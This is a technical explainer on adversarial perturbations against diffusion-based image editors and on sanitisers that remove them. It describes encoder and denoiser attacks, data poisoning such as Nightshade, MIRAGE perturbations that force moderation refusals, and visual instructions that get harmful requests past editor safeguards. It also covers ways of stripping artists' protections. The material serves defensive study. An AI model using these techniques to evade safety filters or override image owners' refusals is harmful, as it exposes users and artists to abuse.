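# Cleaning adversarial images for image generators without using their content or prompts

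## How small changes to an image mislead an image generator

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a machine-learning model misbehave. Researchers first studied these changes in image classifiers, where a barely visible alteration can cause a wrong label. Image generators have a similar weakness. If someone uploads a perturbed photograph to an AI editor and asks for a new background, the editor may return an unusable picture, even though the photograph looks ordinary. Image owners sometimes add such changes, called protective perturbations, to hinder AI editing or imitation. For whoever runs the model, these changes are faults in the input. A sanitiser (papers often say "purifier") removes adversarial perturbations, including protective ones, before the model uses the image.

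Most of the research concerns latent diffusion models, the family to which the openly released text-to-image model Stable Diffusion belongs.

### From upload to edited picture

Latent diffusion models, introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), compress an image before running diffusion on it. A colour photograph of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers. Running a diffusion model on all of them is slow and takes a lot of computation, much of it spent on detail that nobody would notice. An encoder $\mathcal{E}$ therefore turns the image $x$ into a latent $z_0 = \mathcal{E}(x)$, an array with a much smaller height and width. *A Grey-box Attack against Latent Diffusion Model-based Image Editing by Posterior Collapse* (Guo, Lei and colleagues, 2024) gives 8 as the usual reduction factor, so the photograph becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells. A decoder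 $\mathcal{D}$ reverses this, and for an ordinary picture $\mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}(x))$ looks very much like $x$.

An editor then adds random noise to the latent:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise, $t$ counts the noise steps, and $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks from nearly 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows, so the picture gradually fades until almost none of it is left. *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) edits an image by adding noise to it and then having the model remove the noise and fill in whatever it destroyed.

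Taking it out is the job of the denoiser, a network $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)$ that estimates the noise in $z_t$ from the step number $t$ and an encoded form $c$ of the user's prompt. Training adjusts its weights $\theta$ to make this error small:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{den}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert_2^2$$

To edit an image, the editor removes part of the estimated noise, runs the denoiser again on the result, and repeats this for tens of steps. The decoder then turns the final latent into pixels. To edit only one region (inpainting), the user also supplies a mask, and the process leaves the rest of the picture unchanged.

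The uploaded picture enters this pipeline through the encoder, and the prompt enters only at the denoiser. This explains much about how the perturbations and defences work. For example, a defender can retrain the encoder and leave the decoder unchanged, as *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) does. The result then depends partly on how strongly the decoder magnifies any error left in the latent.

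### The perturbation budget

Write $x_{\text{adv}} = x + \delta$ for the perturbed image. The usual constraint is

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \eta$$

which means that no pixel value changes by more than $\eta$, the perturbation budget. An ordinary image file stores the red, green and blue values of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A budget of 16/255 lets each value move up or down by at most 16 of those levels, about 6.3% of the full range, so a value of 120 may end anywhere between 104 and 136. With 8/255 the same value stays between 112 and 128. The rule caps each value separately. It puts no limit on how many of them move.

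The largest changes can be visible, although many papers call the changes "imperceptible". Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, applied six protection methods at 16/255 and found significant distortion in the protected images before any editing. They took this to be about the upper limit of what anyone would realistically publish.

Why does so little suffice? Let $L(x)$ be some measure of how badly the model behaves. To a first approximation,

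$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \nabla L(x)\cdot\delta$$

and the best choice within the budget moves every value by the full $\eta$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. The gain is $\eta$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values over all 786,432 entries. Each contribution is tiny, but they all push the same way, whereas the contributions of random noise mostly cancel. Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, checked this with uniform random noise of the same strength as their computed perturbations. The noise left Stable Diffusion's edits almost unchanged.

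The gradient changes as the image changes, so in practice an attacker takes many small steps. The standard algorithm, projected gradient descent, moves each value slightly in the direction of its gradient's sign, returns any value that exceeds the budget to the nearest allowed value, and repeats. For example, *Mist* (Liang and Wu, 2023) used 100 steps of 1/255 with a total budget of 17/255.

The gradient comes from one model, the surrogate, but someone may later use the image with a different one. This often makes little difference when both models belong to the same family. Guo and colleagues point out that the autoencoder in Stable Diffusion 2.0 is essentially a fine-tuned copy of the one in version 1.5. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, perturbations computed on version 1.5 spoiled edits on version 2.0 about as badly as on 1.5 itself.

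### Pushing the latent, or raising the denoiser's error

An attacker who targets the encoder picks a latent $z_{\text{target}}$, such as the latent of a plain grey image, and looks for the perturbation that brings the encoder's output closest to it:

$$\delta_{\text{enc}} = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\eta}\ \lVert \mathcal{E}(x+\delta) - z_{\text{target}}\rVert_2^2$$

An encoder attack changes an image so slightly that a person still sees, for example, two men at a tennis match, but the denoiser starts from something close to a grey square. Salman and colleagues introduced this attack in their tool PhotoGuard, and *BlurGuard* (2025) still states it in the same form. The attack takes little computation because it uses neither the denoiser nor a prompt. A variant by Guo and colleagues needs access to only 3.39% of the model's parameters. The encoder in these models outputs a mean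 and a variance for each entry of the latent, and their perturbation pushes that whole distribution towards a Gaussian that carries no information about the picture.

The alternative is to take the loss that training made small and make it large again:

$$\delta_{\text{den}} = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\eta}\ \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2$$

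where $z_t$ is the noised latent of $x+\delta$. Nobody can compute the average over all steps and all noise exactly. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, draw a fresh random sample for each gradient step and rely on the steps to average out. They derive the objective from a definition: an adversarial example for a diffusion model is an image to which the model assigns a very low probability, although it looks like a real one.

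*Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation* (2023) reports that perturbations that lower the denoiser's loss also protect images well, and that they blend better with the picture's own edges. So although a high denoiser loss is common in perturbed images, it is not a reliable way to detect them.

A more computationally intensive attack, on the full pipeline, runs the gradient back through the whole editor to push the finished output towards a chosen picture. Salman and colleagues compared it with the encoder attack using the prompt "Two men in a wedding". Under the encoder attack, the editor still produced two men in wedding suits, with visible artefacts. Under the full-pipeline attack, the suits disappeared because the perturbation also overrode the prompt's effect. Running the gradient through all the denoising steps required more memory than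 a 40 GB graphics card has, so they ran it through only a few.

### Spoiled edits, spoiled fine-tuning, poisoned training sets

The same kind of perturbation can do damage at different stages of a model's lifecycle, and the stage determines where an operator has to place a sanitiser.

Spoiling an edit affects only that output. The model's weights don't change, so the model still edits clean photographs normally. PhotoGuard aims to spoil edits this way, using the encoder objective in its basic form and the full-pipeline objective in its stronger form.

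Users fine-tune a copy of a model on a handful of pictures to reproduce a person's face or an artist's style. DreamBooth, a popular technique, retrains the denoiser, while textual inversion learns a new "word" for the subject without changing the model's weights. If the pictures carry perturbations, the customised copy keeps generating poor images of that subject, whatever the prompt. Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Purification with DDIM Metric Loss for Stable Diffusion*, measured the effect on DreamBooth models of celebrity faces. A face detector found no face in 9% of the portraits generated after training on clean photographs, 55% after training on photographs with Anti-DreamBooth perturbations, and 87% after training on photographs with perturbations from PID, a method that targets the encoder.

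Four of the best-known perturbation methods belong mainly here, all of them from 2023:

- AdvDM, the algorithm of Liang and colleagues, raises the denoiser's error. They tested it against textual inversion, style transfer and image-to-image generation, so it covers spoiled edits too.
- Anti-DreamBooth also raises the denoiser's error, but on a moving target, since the model that will do the harm does not exist until someone trains it on the perturbed pictures. Van Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, therefore alternate in one version of their method between computing the perturbation and fine-tuning the surrogate on the result.
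- Mist adds the two objectives together, with a weight that sets the balance between them.
- Glaze, a tool for artists, moves an artwork's features towards those of a copy that a style-transfer model has repainted in another style. This has the shape of the encoder objective, but *Glaze* (2023) limits the visible change with LPIPS, a perceptual measure explained below, in place of a cap on each pixel.

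The choice of objective affects how well a perturbation survives cropping and resizing. Liang and Wu cropped and resized perturbed Van Gogh paintings, then fine-tuned DreamBooth on them. The share of generated images that still resembled the sources was 0.58 with the encoder objective alone and 0.96 with the denoiser objective alone, compared with 0.88 for unperturbed paintings. Under textual inversion, however, perturbations made with the denoiser objective survived cropping far better than those made with the encoder objective.

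Poisoning a training set damages the base model and the results of everyone who uses it. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) perturbs a natural photograph of, say, a dog until its features resemble those of a generated cat, under an LPIPS budget of 0.07. The picture still looks like a dog and is still captioned "dog", but a model trained on enough such pairs draws cats when a user asks for dogs. About 100 samples were enough to do this to a single concept in Stable Diffusion XL. So few are needed because any one concept makes up little of the training data; "dog" accounts for roughly 0.1% of a typical set. Clean pictures of the same concept counteract the poison, and in a model trained from scratch, the number of poisoned samples needed grew in proportion to the number of clean pictures.

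*Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of protective perturbations, separates those that interfere with a finished model, such as PhotoGuard, from those that interfere with training, such as AdvDM, Glaze, Anti-DreamBooth and Nightshade. This division is sound, but an operator also needs to know how much of the training set each method expects to be perturbed. Glaze assumes that most of a small training set is perturbed, whereas Nightshade has to work when only a tiny fraction of a huge one is.

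### What "content-agnostic" means

A sanitiser is content-agnostic when it uses no information about the image's subject, its style or the user's prompt. It applies the same rule $S$ to every image, whether a portrait, a scanned etching or a cartoon. The rule takes in the pixels of an adversarial image $x_{\text{adv}}$, possibly with random noise, and returns a cleaned image $S(x_{\text{adv}})$.

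The definition restricts only the sanitiser's inputs, so the results can still depend on an image's subject and style. Both are present in the pixels, and a sanitiser built on a trained network reflects the statistics of its training images. For example, one that never receives a style label may still clean photographs well but ruin line drawings.

Papers also use similar terms for properties that can occur separately. A method can be independent of the style, the prompt or the perturbation applied. EditorClean, the sanitiser of Zhao and colleagues, is independent of all three. It gives a large image model a text instruction, but the instruction is one fixed sentence asking for the same scene without the noise, and EditorClean does not use the user's prompt. Zhao and colleagues trained it on about 2,000 public images with Gaussian noise added, and used no protected images. LightShed, which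 they describe as related work, learns the characteristic patterns of particular protection schemes and subtracts them. A cleaner of that kind could be independent of style and prompt but still fail on a perturbation that was not in its training data.

Zheng and colleagues call their method "universal", meaning that it works against perturbations aimed at the encoder, the denoiser or both, on several versions of Stable Diffusion, and under varied prompts. However, the quantity it minimises includes a text condition. Good results under many prompts are evidence that the method is robust to the prompt, which is a weaker property than taking no prompt as input.

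"Prompt-agnostic" can also describe the perturbation, whether or not the sanitiser uses a prompt. *Prompt-Agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Customized Diffusion Models* (2024) computes perturbations over a modelled distribution of prompts, so that they work whatever the user types. A perturbation aimed only at the encoder is prompt-agnostic without this modelling, because the damage occurs before the prompt enters the pipeline.

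### PSNR, LPIPS and FID

To judge a sanitiser by its effect on editing, researchers usually edit the clean original and the treated image with the same prompt and random seed, then compare the outputs.

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, compares two images pixel by pixel. With values scaled to run from 0 to 1,

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{1}{\text{MSE}}\right)\ \text{dB}$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. Higher is better, and each extra 10 dB means one tenth of the error. Zhao and colleagues tested AdvPaint, a perturbation designed against inpainting, on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Edits of the uncleaned images scored 13.83 dB, a mean squared error of about 0.041. After EditorClean the score was 19.35 dB, or about 0.012. In grey levels, the typical discrepancy fell from roughly 52 to 27 out of 255. (The scores are averages of decibels over many images, so the converted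 errors are typical values and not exact means.)

A discrepancy of 27 grey levels may not mean that an edit has failed. In a test by Salman and colleagues over 60 edits, harmless random noise on the input gave a PSNR of 19.21 dB, their encoder attack 14.91 dB and their full-pipeline attack 13.58 dB. The comparison is rough because the pictures and prompts differ from those of Zhao and colleagues, but it suggests that a user may accept an edit that scores near 19 dB. A prompt has many good answers, and PSNR measures closeness to only one of them, so the score drops if the editor draws a perfectly good tree slightly to the left.

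LPIPS, or learned perceptual image patch similarity, is less sensitive to such shifts. It passes both images through a pretrained network and measures the distance between the network's internal features for each. Identical images score 0, and lower is better. In the AdvPaint test, the score fell from 0.581 to 0.270 after cleaning.

FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares two sets of images. A pretrained classifier turns every image into a list of features, and the measure summarises each set by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of those features:

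$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert_2^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

Lower FID is also better, and in the same test it went from 78.75 to 21.07. FID describes whole sets of images, so a good score can hide a minority of ruined pictures. The score also depends heavily on which images are in each set and how many there are. Liang and Wu compared 50 generated images per model with a small group of source paintings and got 237.56 for textual inversion with no perturbation, three times the score that Zhao and colleagues recorded for their most badly damaged edits. FID scores from different papers are therefore not comparable, and even scores within one paper mean little without the score for clean images.

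## Deciding which altered images to clean

A sanitiser alters every image it processes, including unperturbed ones. Before using a sanitiser, an operator should therefore find out whether perturbed images harm the model.

### Perturbations that fail on other editors

Zhao and colleagues computed perturbations on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and gave the altered images to five other editors: Seedream, Qwen-Image, Step1X-Edit, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Pro. All five carried out the requested edits, and the results looked about as good as edits of clean images. For this test, they reported only examples, such as a kitten moved indoors and onto a table, and no measurements. We therefore know that a perturbation can fail on a different editor, but not how often it does.

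*MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often edits of perturbed pictures fail in GPT-Image-2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and Grok Imagine. The study perturbed 148 pictures at 16/255 with four existing methods, including both versions of PhotoGuard, using the open-weight editor Flux Klein 4B as the surrogate. A vision-language model judged that between 2.0% and 14.2% of the edits failed, depending on the method and the editor. Even these rates may overstate the effect, since editors sometimes fail on clean pictures too, and the paper reports no failure rate for those.

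Perturbations computed on one of these editors can still damage its edits. Zhao and colleagues also computed PhotoGuard, AdvDM and Mist perturbations on Step1X-Edit, one of the five editors that had performed well. Compared with edits of clean pictures, edits of the perturbed pictures scored between 17.74 and 20.13 dB in PSNR, with an FID of 118 to 126. Cleaning with EditorClean raised PSNR to about 22.6 to 23 dB and lowered FID to 52 to 57. By CLIP score, an automatic measure of agreement between text and image, the damaged edits matched their prompts as well as the clean edits did, so a test that checked only whether the editor followed the prompt would have missed the damage.

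An operator should test with perturbations computed on its own model. This matters most for open-weight models and models that reuse a public autoencoder, because anyone can compute gradients through the public weights. If the encoder is private, ordinary protective perturbations may have so little effect that cleaning every upload isn't worthwhile.

### Pictures that trigger a refusal

Closed commercial editors usually run a moderation filter on each upload and refuse to edit a picture that appears to break their rules. Nasery and colleagues designed MIRAGE to alter an innocent picture so that it triggers this filter and the service refuses every edit, whatever the prompt.

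They had no access to the filters, so they used eight open models as surrogates. Most of these turn an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the image shows. The basic objective is

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\eta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{y\in\mathcal{T}}\cos\big(F_i(x+\delta),\,F_i(y)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is a small set of images and captions that represent prohibited content, and $F_i$ is the embedding from surrogate $i$. The perturbation moves the picture towards the prohibited examples in all the surrogates at once. If the surrogates agree, an unseen filter is likely to make the same mistake.

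At 16/255, GPT-Image refused all 148 pictures, Grok 94.0% and Gemini 88.5%. Nasery and colleagues also varied the budget on a subset of 48 photographs of people:

| Refusal rate by budget | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image | 7.1% | 50.0% | 89.6% | 100.0% |
| Gemini | 0.0% | 16.7% | 75.0% | 100.0% |
| Grok | 4.8% | 22.9% | 77.1% | 100.0% |

PSNR, LPIPS and FID can't detect a failure that ends in a refusal, because there is no output to compare. An operator would have to track refusal rates instead.

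Simple cleaning methods (JPEG compression at quality 50, a slight blur and halving the picture's size) all left the refusal rate at 100% on all three services. Nasery and colleagues also had a local diffusion model denoise the pictures first. This is computationally heavy and still left most of the refusals in place, with rates of 56.2% on GPT-Image, 64.6% on Gemini and 78.0% on Grok.

A sanitiser placed after the filter never receives the images the filter refuses, while one placed before it changes what the filter examines, which an operator may not want in a safety check. Nasery and colleagues argue that companies will accept false refusals anyway, because producing a harmful image is far worse for them than refusing a harmless request.

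Nasery and colleagues' results reflect the services as they were in June 2026. The success rate against Grok fluctuated considerably between the beginning and middle of that month, which they took to mean that providers may update their filters without notice. MIRAGE alone gives little protection against a local editor that has no filter. In a preliminary test, they added a PhotoGuard-style term to the objective and showed example pictures that the commercial services refused and that a local model edited badly.

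### Harmful requests inside the picture

Some altered images are meant to make an editor produce something harmful. In *AdvI2I*, Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025) showed that a faint perturbation can lead an image-to-image model to return sexual or violent pictures in response to a harmless prompt. Visible marks or text in an image can also carry a harmful request. In *When the Prompt Becomes Visual*, Hou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 1,054 such images on four commercial editors, and on average 85.7% got past the safeguards.

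Cleaning may help against faint perturbations, but it will not help against visible instructions, because a good sanitiser preserves what a person can see. A sanitiser that erased handwriting and arrows would also ruin comics, diagrams and photographs of street signs.

Images with visible instructions need a check on what those instructions would make the editor do. Hou and colleagues tried prompting the editor's own vision-language component to judge, before editing, whether the result would be safe. On an open-weight version of Qwen-Image-Edit, this reduced the share of images that got through only from 100% to 66.9%. The check also isn't content-agnostic, because it has to interpret the picture.

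### An attack or a refusal of consent

A content-agnostic sanitiser treats malicious and protective perturbations alike. Zhang and colleagues point out that calling a perturbation an attack assumes something about who added it and why. In their survey, they call the image's owner the "protector" and the operator of the unwanted AI system the "adversary", which reverses the usual terms in security research.

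Suppose someone uploads a portrait with a protective perturbation. Cleaning it helps the person who added the protection if the portrait is the uploader's own, but overrides a stranger's refusal to have it edited if the uploader copied it from that stranger's profile. The pixels are the same in both cases. Nasery and colleagues describe people in the stranger's position, whose photographs others edit "without their knowledge or agreement" for purposes that include fraud, harassment and defamation.

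The case for cleaning starts with the harm that altered images do to the service and its users. Customers who upload a perturbed picture in good faith get a broken result, and they may not know the picture was altered. Zeng and colleagues see an "urgent need for stronger security measures" against the misuse of image-to-image models. Poisoned training data can also affect people who never copied anyone's work. Kyte-Zable, in an outline for an article about Glaze and Nightshade, suggests that poisoning could disrupt medical models that learn from users' images. The risk depends on where a model's training images come from, and it is much lower for a developer with a controlled source of medical images than for one who scrapes the web.

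The makers of Glaze and Nightshade focus on the harm to artists. Ben Zhao, who leads the project at the University of Chicago, described Nightshade to Communications of the ACM as a response to companies that scrape images "despite opt-out lists and other measures". He wants it to make training on unlicensed work too risky. Cheap, reliable cleaning would remove that risk.

The Glaze team has also responded to Hönig, Rando, Carlini and Tramèr, who showed that an image-restoration technique could undo much of Glaze's effect. The team took their message to be that imperfect protection is worse than none, and disagreed: "Security is an ongoing battle". It argued that virus scanners and spam filters are useful without being perfect, and that there are "real harms done to artists on a daily basis". Some artists see the tools similarly. Brown Political Review, a student magazine, reported that the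 artist McKernan regards Glaze as a "mace and…ax" against companies like Stability AI.

Researchers who build removal tools don't necessarily want operators to use them on artists' work. In *LightShed*, Hanna Foerster and colleagues (2025) call their method a "depoisoning attack". Their group at TU Darmstadt wrote in *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) that Glaze and Nightshade offer "only a false sense of protection". But Foerster told the University of Cambridge, "We must let creatives know that they are still at risk", and her co-author Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi called the work "a chance to co-evolve defenses". Artists have downloaded the two tools almost nine million times, so many people may be relying on protection that no longer works. That risk is a reason to publish the weakness, but it doesn't give operators permission to exploit it.

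Operators can exclude altered images from training data instead of cleaning them. LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and wrongly flagged no clean ones. Leaving out the images such a detector flags would keep nearly all of the known poison out of the training set. It would also respect the artist's refusal to have the work used for training, which is what Ben Zhao wants Nightshade to achieve. The detector may miss images altered by a new tool, but exclusion still addresses most of the concern about poisoned data, so an operator who prefers to clean a flagged image and train on it needs some further justification.

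An editing service has a harder choice, because the customer is waiting for a result and may own the picture. The service could ask the customer to confirm ownership before cleaning, but customers can lie. Zhao and colleagues note that a service's standard preprocessing can also unintentionally weaken protections. They recommend that image owners not rely on perturbations alone, and that platforms add records of where an image came from, enforce their own rules, and have people review high-stakes cases.

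### What the law says about removing protections

No published US ruling appears to address protective perturbations in images. The most relevant statute is section 1201 of US copyright law, which Congress passed in 1998 to stop people from breaking digital locks. Under it, a person circumvents a protection if they "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" it without the copyright owner's authority. Cleaning an image could easily fit that definition, but the definition applies only if the perturbation is a type of protection the statute covers.

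The US Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* (2026) distinguishes access controls from copy controls. Access controls, such as the password on a music streaming service, keep people from reaching a work. Copy controls protect the owner's exclusive rights, such as the right to reproduce the work. The statute generally prohibits circumventing access controls but does not prohibit circumventing copy controls. It also prohibits supplying tools or services primarily designed to circumvent either type.

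Recent cases about AI training concern access controls. In August 2026, Judge Saylor allowed record companies to add a section 1201 claim to their lawsuit against Suno, an AI music company that had downloaded recordings from YouTube (Saylor, 2026, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ First Motion to Amend the Complaint*). The companies allege that Suno got around a cipher that hides the address of each media file. Suno replied that anyone can play the videos for free, so the cipher controls only copying. Saylor held that the claim was plausible because, on the facts alleged, YouTube's player was the only authorised way to reach the recordings, but he did not decide who was right.

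His reasoning suggests that a perturbation is not an access control. He cited an earlier appeals ruling that the statute does not naturally cover a measure that "leaves another route wide open", like a lock on the back door of a house whose front door has none. Anyone with a browser can open a perturbed picture on a public page without a key or special player. A model also receives every pixel, though it interprets them badly, which counts against any argument by an owner that the perturbation controls the model's access to the work.

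A California court took a similar view earlier, in *Hattler v. Ashton* (2017), which the legal publisher Chambers cites in an overview of scraping lawsuits. The court read "access" narrowly, excluding technologies that let people reach a work but restrict copying.

Other courts have recently read the term more broadly. *This Week in the “DMCA Eating Copyright Law”* (2026), a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, criticised a ruling in *Cordova v. Huneault* that treated YouTube's barrier to downloading as an access control. The post argued that nearly everything on the modern web sits behind some such barrier, so "ordinary data collection and analysis" could start to count as circumvention. *Suno, Yout, Perplexity AI and §1201* (2025), from Authors Alliance, described a series of AI lawsuits with similar claims. A company that scrapes images may face more legal risk from how it obtained a picture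 than from cleaning it afterwards.

A court might instead treat a perturbation as a copy control, although it doesn't stop anyone from copying the file. Section 1201 would then not prohibit the cleaning itself, but whoever supplied the tool or service for it could be liable. JPEG compression has many other uses, so it is hard to call it "primarily designed" for circumvention. A product sold to strip artists' protections, or an editing service that advertised doing so, would face much more legal risk. The exemptions that the Librarian of Congress grants every three years cannot permit anyone to supply such products or services.

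Even if the cleaning is lawful, the operator's later use of the image may infringe copyright. Whether the owner has a claim depends partly on what the perturbation was protecting. Copyright covers specific expression, not style, as legal analysts noted when ChatGPT users began making pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli. An artist who uses Glaze to prevent imitation may therefore have no copyright claim over the imitation. A person in a photograph may have no claim either, because the copyright often belongs to the photographer.

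The European Union's 2001 copyright directive protects effective technological measures that restrict unauthorised acts in respect of a work, a wider category than access controls. The AI Act, as Zhang and colleagues note, also requires providers of general-purpose models to honour machine-readable copyright reservations. A machine may be able to detect a perturbation, but it cannot tell from the perturbation which rights the owner reserves, so an artist who wants to rely on this rule would be safer adding an explicit notice.

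## Cleaning with compression, noise or a separate diffusion model

Operators can clean uploads by saving them as JPEGs, as many web services already do with every picture. More elaborate methods pass the picture through a second image model before the editor receives it. None of these methods changes the editor itself. They all rely on the perturbation being small and fine-grained, which it must be to stay inconspicuous, and on it rarely resembling the detail in ordinary pictures. However, a lot of real detail is also small and fine-grained, so cleaning can remove that too.

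### JPEG compression

JPEG software first converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and usually halves the width and height of the colour channels. It then cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values and rewrites every block as a weighted sum of 64 fixed wave patterns. The weight, or coefficient, of each pattern is

$$F(u,v)=\frac{C(u)\,C(v)}{4}\sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7} f(x,y)\,\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\,\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}$$

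where $f(x,y)$ is the value at position $(x,y)$, $C(0)=1/\sqrt2$, and $C$ is 1 otherwise. $F(0,0)$ reflects the average of the block. As $u$ and $v$ grow, the patterns get finer, up to one that alternates from nearly every pixel to the next.

So far the block has lost nothing. The loss comes from rounding. The software divides each coefficient by a step size $q$, rounds the result to a whole number and stores that number. Whoever opens the file gets back

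$$\hat F(u,v) = q(u,v)\cdot\operatorname{round}\!\left(\frac{F(u,v)}{q(u,v)}\right)$$

The steps are larger for fine patterns, because people notice errors in them less, so compression removes fine-grained perturbations but mostly keeps coarse ones. In the standard table for brightness, which common software applies at quality 50, the step is 16 for the block's average and 99 for the finest diagonal pattern. If a perturbation contributes a coefficient of 20, a step of 99 removes it, because 20/99 is about 0.2, which rounds to 0. With a step of 16, 20/16 is 1.25, which rounds to 1, and the contribution is restored as 16.

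A coefficient of 20 is realistic. The transform preserves the sum of squares, so a perturbation that moves every brightness value in a block by 16 levels, up or down in no regular pattern, produces 64 coefficients with a typical size of 16.

JPEG rounds the sum of the picture and the perturbation, so it also removes the picture's own faint detail, such as film grain, skin texture or the weave of a canvas. In a heavily textured block, the perturbation can also push a coefficient past a rounding boundary, and JPEG then enlarges the damage. For example, with a step of 99, a picture's own coefficient of 40 would round to 0, but if the perturbation adds 20, the total of 60 rounds to 99.

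In *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (2023), Sandoval-Segura, Geiping and Goldstein proposed JPEG compression as a way around protective perturbations. Later tests gave mixed results. In *Can Protective Perturbation Safeguard Personal Data from Being Exploited by Stable Diffusion?*, Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2023; not the group that built EditorClean) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on portraits with AdvDM perturbations of 8/255. Compressing the portraits first at a JPEG setting of 40 lowered the FID of the generated faces from 424.7 to 129.8, close to the 119.8 for clean portraits. But in *Pixel is a Barrier*, Xue and Chen (2024) edited pictures with perturbations of 16/255, and JPEG at quality 65 had almost no effect. FID fell from 297 to 296 for AdvDM and from 375 to 359 for PhotoGuard, compared with 166 for edits of clean pictures.

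The rounding steps probably explain much of this gap. At quality 40, nearly all of the 64 brightness steps are large enough to erase a coefficient of 8, the typical size for an irregular perturbation of 8 levels. At quality 65, about 25 of the 64 are too small to erase a coefficient of 16. The rounding steps can't explain the whole gap, because the two experiments also differ in task. The shape of the perturbation matters too. In tests by Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, all at 16/255, JPEG raised the PSNR of edits by 3.1 dB for AdvPaint but only 0.6 dB for AdvDM.

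JPEG compression needs no model or graphics card and takes a few milliseconds for a picture of ordinary size. It relies on the perturbation being weak as well as fine-grained. The operator has to choose a quality setting low enough to remove the strongest perturbation they expect, and that setting also degrades every clean picture.

### Blur, resizing and added noise

A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Zhao, Duan and colleagues used a window of 7 by 7 pixels with a standard deviation of 1.5. At that setting, a ripple that repeats every 4 pixels keeps about 5% of its height, and one that repeats every 16 pixels keeps about 86%. Because blur has no threshold, it shrinks strong detail by the same proportion as a weak perturbation of the same width, whereas JPEG spares a sharp edge because its coefficients are large. Blur still did slightly better than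 JPEG on the AdvDM portraits, with an FID of 119.2, about the same as for clean portraits.

Shrinking a picture also averages neighbouring pixels. Halving the width and height by averaging groups of four pixels reduces an irregular change of 16 levels to about 8, while a change that covers the whole group stays at 16. Xue and Chen cropped pictures by 20% and enlarged them back to full size. For AdvDM at 16/255, this lowered the FID of edits from 297 to 210, far better than JPEG in the same test. However, few customers of an editing service would accept losing the borders of their pictures.

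Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* that adding random noise does not remove the perturbation. Noise can still weaken its effect, probably because the perturbation's many small contributions add up only for pixel values close to those it was computed for. Adding the noise took 143 milliseconds per picture on an ordinary processor in their experiments. It leaves the picture grainy, so the obvious next step is to remove the grain with a model.

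### DiffPure: bury the perturbation, then denoise

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure to protect image classifiers. It follows the same procedure as SDEdit, but its purpose is to get the same picture back. The first step noises the perturbed image $x_{\text{adv}}$ in the way an editor noises a latent:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\;x_{\text{adv}} + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\;\epsilon$$

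Here $t^*$ runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (only noise). A pretrained diffusion model then denoises the result. The model Nie and colleagues used works directly on pixels, has no encoder, and takes no prompt.

At $t^*=0.1$, or 100 of the usual 1,000 steps, the most common noise schedule gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.90. The formula then multiplies the picture by 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32, on a scale where pixel values run from −1 to 1. If a perturbation has raised a pixel value from 120 to 136, the clean and perturbed values are about 15 grey levels apart after the multiplication, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 41 levels. Nobody could tell with any confidence from a single noisy pixel which value it started from.

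Nie and colleagues proved a general version of this. As more noise is added to clean and perturbed images, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their distributions, a measure of how different the two are, shrinks continuously until the distributions coincide.

At practical noise levels, however, the noise hides the perturbation without destroying it. Someone who knew the exact pattern could still detect it by multiplying it with the noisy picture pixel by pixel and adding up the products, because most of the noise would cancel. The denoiser doesn't have the pattern to compare against. It was trained to recover ordinary pictures from random noise, so it tends to replace the remaining fine variation with the kind that ordinary pictures contain. DiffPure thus relies on the perturbation being small compared with the noise and unlike natural detail, but not on any particular model or objective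 having produced it. Nie and colleagues list corruptions that change an image's colours among the things DiffPure can't repair.

The denoiser has to guess whatever the noise has hidden, including the picture's own detail. Nie and colleagues bounded the distance between the clean image $x$ and the cleaned image $\hat x$, with a probability as close to 1 as one likes:

$$\lVert \hat x - x\rVert \;\le\; \lVert\delta\rVert + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma(t^*)}-1}\;C_1 + \gamma(t^*)\,C_2$$

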